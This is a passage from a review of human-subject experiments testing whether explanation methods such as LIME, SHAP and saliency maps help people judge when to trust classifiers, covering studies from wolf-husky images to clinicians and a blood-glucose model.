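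In another experiment, crowd workers used LIME to improve the worse classifier. Ten workers marked highlighted words they thought the classifier shouldn't use, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it once for each worker, without the words that worker had marked. More workers then did the same with the retrained classifiers, for three rounds in total. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers never saw those pages and knew nothing about machine learning. This is the most convincing of LIME's human experiments because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the classifier. A comparison group that deleted words from an ordinary list of frequent words would make it stronger.

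The best-known experiment used photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. It learned to answer "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again.

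| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These are large changes, but the experiment had no control group. Students who looked at the same ten pictures a second time without explanations might also have noticed the snow, and being asked the same question again may have suggested that something was wrong. The experiment also didn't include a good classifier. Students were right to trust this one less, but an explanation that made them suspicious of every classifier would have produced the same result.

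Both datasets also had flaws that were easy to recognise, because "Posting" is obviously not a religious word and snow is obviously not part of a wolf. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME with simulated users, which were computer programs built to recognise every untrustworthy feature they were shown. LIME did well in those tests too, but a real user may fail to recognise such features.

### Flaws that nobody has pointed out

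Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when users don't know what to look for. They trained some image classifiers to rely on a spurious feature, such as a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and others to ignore it. Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, judged classifiers of dog breeds. Only some of them were warned about possible spurious features.

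Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw only its predictions. Others also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- SmoothGrad, a saliency map that averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image.
- TCAV, which scores how much the output depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes.
- The training images that had most influence on the prediction.

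The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led people to reject the flawed model conclusively without a warning, and that only TCAV did with one. That is a slightly harsh reading of the table. Without a warning, SmoothGrad lowered the median rating for the flawed model from 4 to 3 and left the sound model at 4, so people's trust was slightly better placed. A rating of 3 might prompt a further check. The training images lowered both medians to 3, which looks like general caution. The medians are probably fairly noisy, since people who had a warning but no explanation preferred the flawed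 model to the sound one.

They also examined the saliency maps, using X-rays of hands. When a classifier relied on a tag in the X-ray, four gradient-based methods usually highlighted the tag. But they also tended to highlight it when the classifier ignored it. The maps for that classifier scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for similarity to a map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses it, as one might expect from Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about spurious features. None of the methods reliably revealed a classifier's reliance on a blurred background.

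An engineer who inspects only X-rays without tags has an even harder task, because there is no tag to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps for sound and flawed classifiers differed on such images, often considerably. But the engineer normally has only one classifier and doesn't know what its map would look like if the classifier were sound. Adebayo and colleagues advise users to look at images that contain the suspected feature, but users can only do this if they already suspect one.

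*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, proposes a way to compare how well different explanation methods detect unknown spurious features, and argues more optimistically that some may be effective. Even if a method's output contains the necessary information, a person still has to notice it. Adebayo and colleagues tested neither LIME nor SHAP, and their experiments covered only images.

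### Advice that is sometimes wrong

A more direct way to test whether explanations help people place their trust better is to give people advice that is sometimes wrong, and compare advice with explanations to advice alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They recruited 1,626 people from a crowd-working site, not all of whom passed the screening. One of the researchers was Marco Tulio Ribeiro, the lead author of LIME.

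"Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?" criticises earlier studies that seemed to show a benefit from explanations. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the model alone 87.0 per cent, and people with the model's help 74.6 per cent. The help improved people's accuracy, but they would have done better still by accepting every answer the model gave. The same was true of the other studies the paper reviewed, so any explanation that encouraged people to defer to the model would have looked like a success.

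Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and models were about equally good. Some participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive, with help from a model that was right 84 per cent of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 65 per cent of the time. In each task, some participants saw only the model's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either words highlighted by LIME or a phrase chosen by one of the researchers. The logic questions had written explanations.

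On all three tasks, participants who had the model's help were more accurate than either people or the model alone, but adding explanations didn't significantly improve their accuracy. For beer reviews, average accuracy was 89 per cent when participants saw only the model's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when LIME also highlighted the words that supported the answer. Explanations written by people did no better, so LIME's limits can't fully explain the lack of improvement.

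Explaining the model's answer brought no overall gain on beer reviews and law questions because it helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, the explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes on books were obvious enough for participants to learn to be careful. These comparisons rest on only eight model mistakes in each set of reviews and seven in the law questions.

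They also tried explaining both possible answers when the model was unsure and only its preferred answer when it was confident. As intended, people then agreed with the model less often in the uncertain cases. But someone who doubts a wrong answer to a law question may still be unable to work out the right one, and people's accuracy didn't improve significantly.

Specialists may also trust a model too much because of explanations. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations misled data scientists into overtrusting models when deciding whether to deploy them. But that work relied on people's ratings of their own trust, which may not match what they would do.

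### When the explanation is perfectly faithful

LIME and SHAP scores can be wrong or hard to interpret. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested an explanation that is close to ideal, the full formula of a linear model. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the model's help. Some saw the formula, which is as faithful as an explanation can be, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary flats.

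The four experiments had 3,800 participants. Seeing the formula helped them understand the model, and those who saw the two-feature version were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary flats, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Their estimates would have been more accurate if they had followed the predictions exactly.

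The more surprising result came from an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added \$350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see this rule followed the bad prediction more closely than people who couldn't, even though the rule could have helped them spot the mistake. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to American averages, found the same result.

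The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. The fourth experiment added a message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the model when there was no message, but did about as well as the others when there was one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the strange flat. Their explanation fits the results, though the third experiment changed other things too. It also suggests two easy remedies, asking users for their own judgement first and warning them about unusual cases.

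The explanation in these experiments was exact, and people could use it to predict the model's output, but it made them worse at catching a large error. This is evidence against the idea that a faithful explanation automatically helps people judge when to trust a model. The result may not apply to SHAP scores, since a list of scores is not the same as a formula, or to specialists, since none of the participants were specialists.

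Participants' stated confidence also predicted their behaviour poorly. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula said they were slightly more confident in the model than people who saw the eight-feature black box, but they departed from the model's predictions just as much.

### Experiments with clinicians

Doctors know far more about their patients than crowd workers know about New York flats, so they might be better at recognising when a model's reason is bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, 226 clinicians saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged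 whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a summary of the study, reports that the clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 per cent over their baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 per cent when they saw the biased model's predictions, and adding explanations did not restore it.

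The rise of 4.4 per cent can't be credited to the explanation alone, because it includes the effect of the prediction. The result for the biased model matters more, because the explanations contained a clue to the bias. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' own university, the University of Michigan, says the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

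In the similar experiment with wolves and huskies, the explanation also pointed to something irrelevant, but most of the students noticed. The pictures may partly explain the difference. A highlighted patch of snow is easy to recognise, while a highlighted patch of an X-ray shows which area the model relied on but not whether it responded to the bone or to the lung behind it. The students had also taken a course in machine learning and only had to judge the classifier, whereas the clinicians had to diagnose a patient.

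Other clinical experiments suggest that an explanation usually adds little once a doctor has seen the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also had a SmoothGrad map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias.

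*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* measured how much a model's suggestions influenced doctors, rather than how accurate the doctors' decisions were. Each of 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients. For some patients they saw a dose suggested by a model, and for others they also saw which features had mattered most. The suggestions changed the doctors' prescriptions significantly, but adding the features did not increase the effect. Doctors who said the explanations were useful were no more likely to have been influenced by them.

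Participants in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* received only correct advice, as the researchers acknowledge, so anything that made them follow it more often would have improved their accuracy. The wolf experiment had the opposite problem, since the classifier was bad and any increase in suspicion counted as a success. Neither design can show that people became better at telling good advice from bad.

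### A fault that accuracy missed

SHAP has helped expose a serious fault in at least one realistic model. Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, trained two neural networks to predict the blood glucose of a woman with type 1 diabetes. Both used her glucose readings, insulin doses and the carbohydrate she ate. One received the doses and meals as recorded, while the other first used standard absorption curves to convert them into estimates of how much insulin and carbohydrate was still active in her body.

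| | Recorded doses and meals | With absorption curves |
|---|---|---|
| Error 30 minutes ahead (mg/dl) | 21.43 | 21.67 |
| Error 60 minutes ahead (mg/dl) | 33.16 | 33.45 |
| Effect of insulin according to SHAP | raises predicted glucose | mainly lowers it |

The first network had a very slightly lower root mean square error. But insulin lowers blood glucose, so the SHAP plot showed that this network had learned something physiologically wrong. The likely reason is that people with diabetes take insulin when they eat, in doses roughly proportional to the meal. The network could predict well from the combined effect of insulin and food without separating the two.

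The fault matters when someone uses the network to choose an insulin dose. Prendin and colleagues connected each network to a simple program that tries several doses and picks the one that brings predicted glucose closest to a target, with a penalty for large doses. If the network predicts that insulin raises glucose, the best dose for a patient whose glucose is too high appears to be none. In simulations of five periods after meals, the program never recommended insulin with the faulty network, and glucose stayed in the healthy range for a median of 60.9 per cent of the time, the same as without advice. With the other network, using predictions 30 minutes ahead, the median was 80.7 per cent.

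In this case SHAP revealed a fault that test accuracy had missed, but the evidence is narrow. It comes from one patient and a few simulated meals, and Prendin and colleagues designed the two networks to illustrate the point. They also already knew what insulin does, whereas a scientist studying an unfamiliar hormone would have had no reason to doubt the plot.

People could also have found the fault without SHAP. The dosing program already ran the network with different doses, and anyone who compared the outputs would have seen predicted glucose rise with insulin. But SHAP drew attention to insulin without anyone having to think of that test. The choice of value function still matters, because large doses usually accompany large meals, so conditional SHAP might have given insulin a positive score in the sound network too.

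### When methods disagree

A user who runs two attribution methods on the same prediction may get different feature rankings even if neither method has failed. The methods may use different references or treat correlated features differently.

When two methods rank a model's inputs differently, keeping the ranking that makes more sense is a bad rule for someone checking the model for faults, because a sensible-looking explanation is the least likely to reveal a fault. People can even build a model deliberately so that its explanations mislead. If one method ranks a patient's symptoms highest and another ranks the hospital's ID number highest, the second ranking is the one to investigate. The user can change the ID number, run the model again and see whether the output changes.

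Researchers often compare explanations by asking people which they prefer. Bansal and colleagues chose their combination of model and explanation method partly because human judges consistently ranked it highest. This was a reasonable way to give explanations a good chance in their experiment, but the ranking doesn't show which explanation was most faithful. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians said how understandable and useful they found different explanations of a model that predicts whether patients need hospital care. Such answers can help a designer make a clearer display, but they are a poor substitute for measuring decisions, because the intensive-care doctors' opinions of their explanations didn't match the influence those explanations had.

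### How often researchers test explanations on people

Few studies of explainable AI test explanations on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested an evaluation by people. The researchers read those papers, set 16 aside as off topic and found that 128 of the rest had tested their explanations on people, which is 0.7 per cent of the full collection.

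The true share is probably higher, because this calculation assumes that none of the roughly 18,000 unread papers contains such a test. The search looked for words such as "human" or "user" close to words such as "experiment", "trial", "evaluation" or "interview". It didn't include the word "study", so an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" would not have matched. For example, the abstract of Bansal and colleagues' paper mentions "user studies" but contains none of the required combinations.

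Suh and colleagues reply that even if their estimate were too low by a factor of ten, only 7 per cent of papers would have evaluated explanations with users. The share could be higher in some parts of the field. They cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five evaluated explanations with users. On either estimate, most papers that propose or apply an explanation method offer no evidence from users that it helps them.

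The tests that do exist vary widely in quality. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and many used students instead of the pilots or doctors the explanations were meant for. Some compared the new explanation with an obviously worse one, such as a text with grammatical errors. Others only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, which doesn't test whether they could tell a right prediction from a wrong one.
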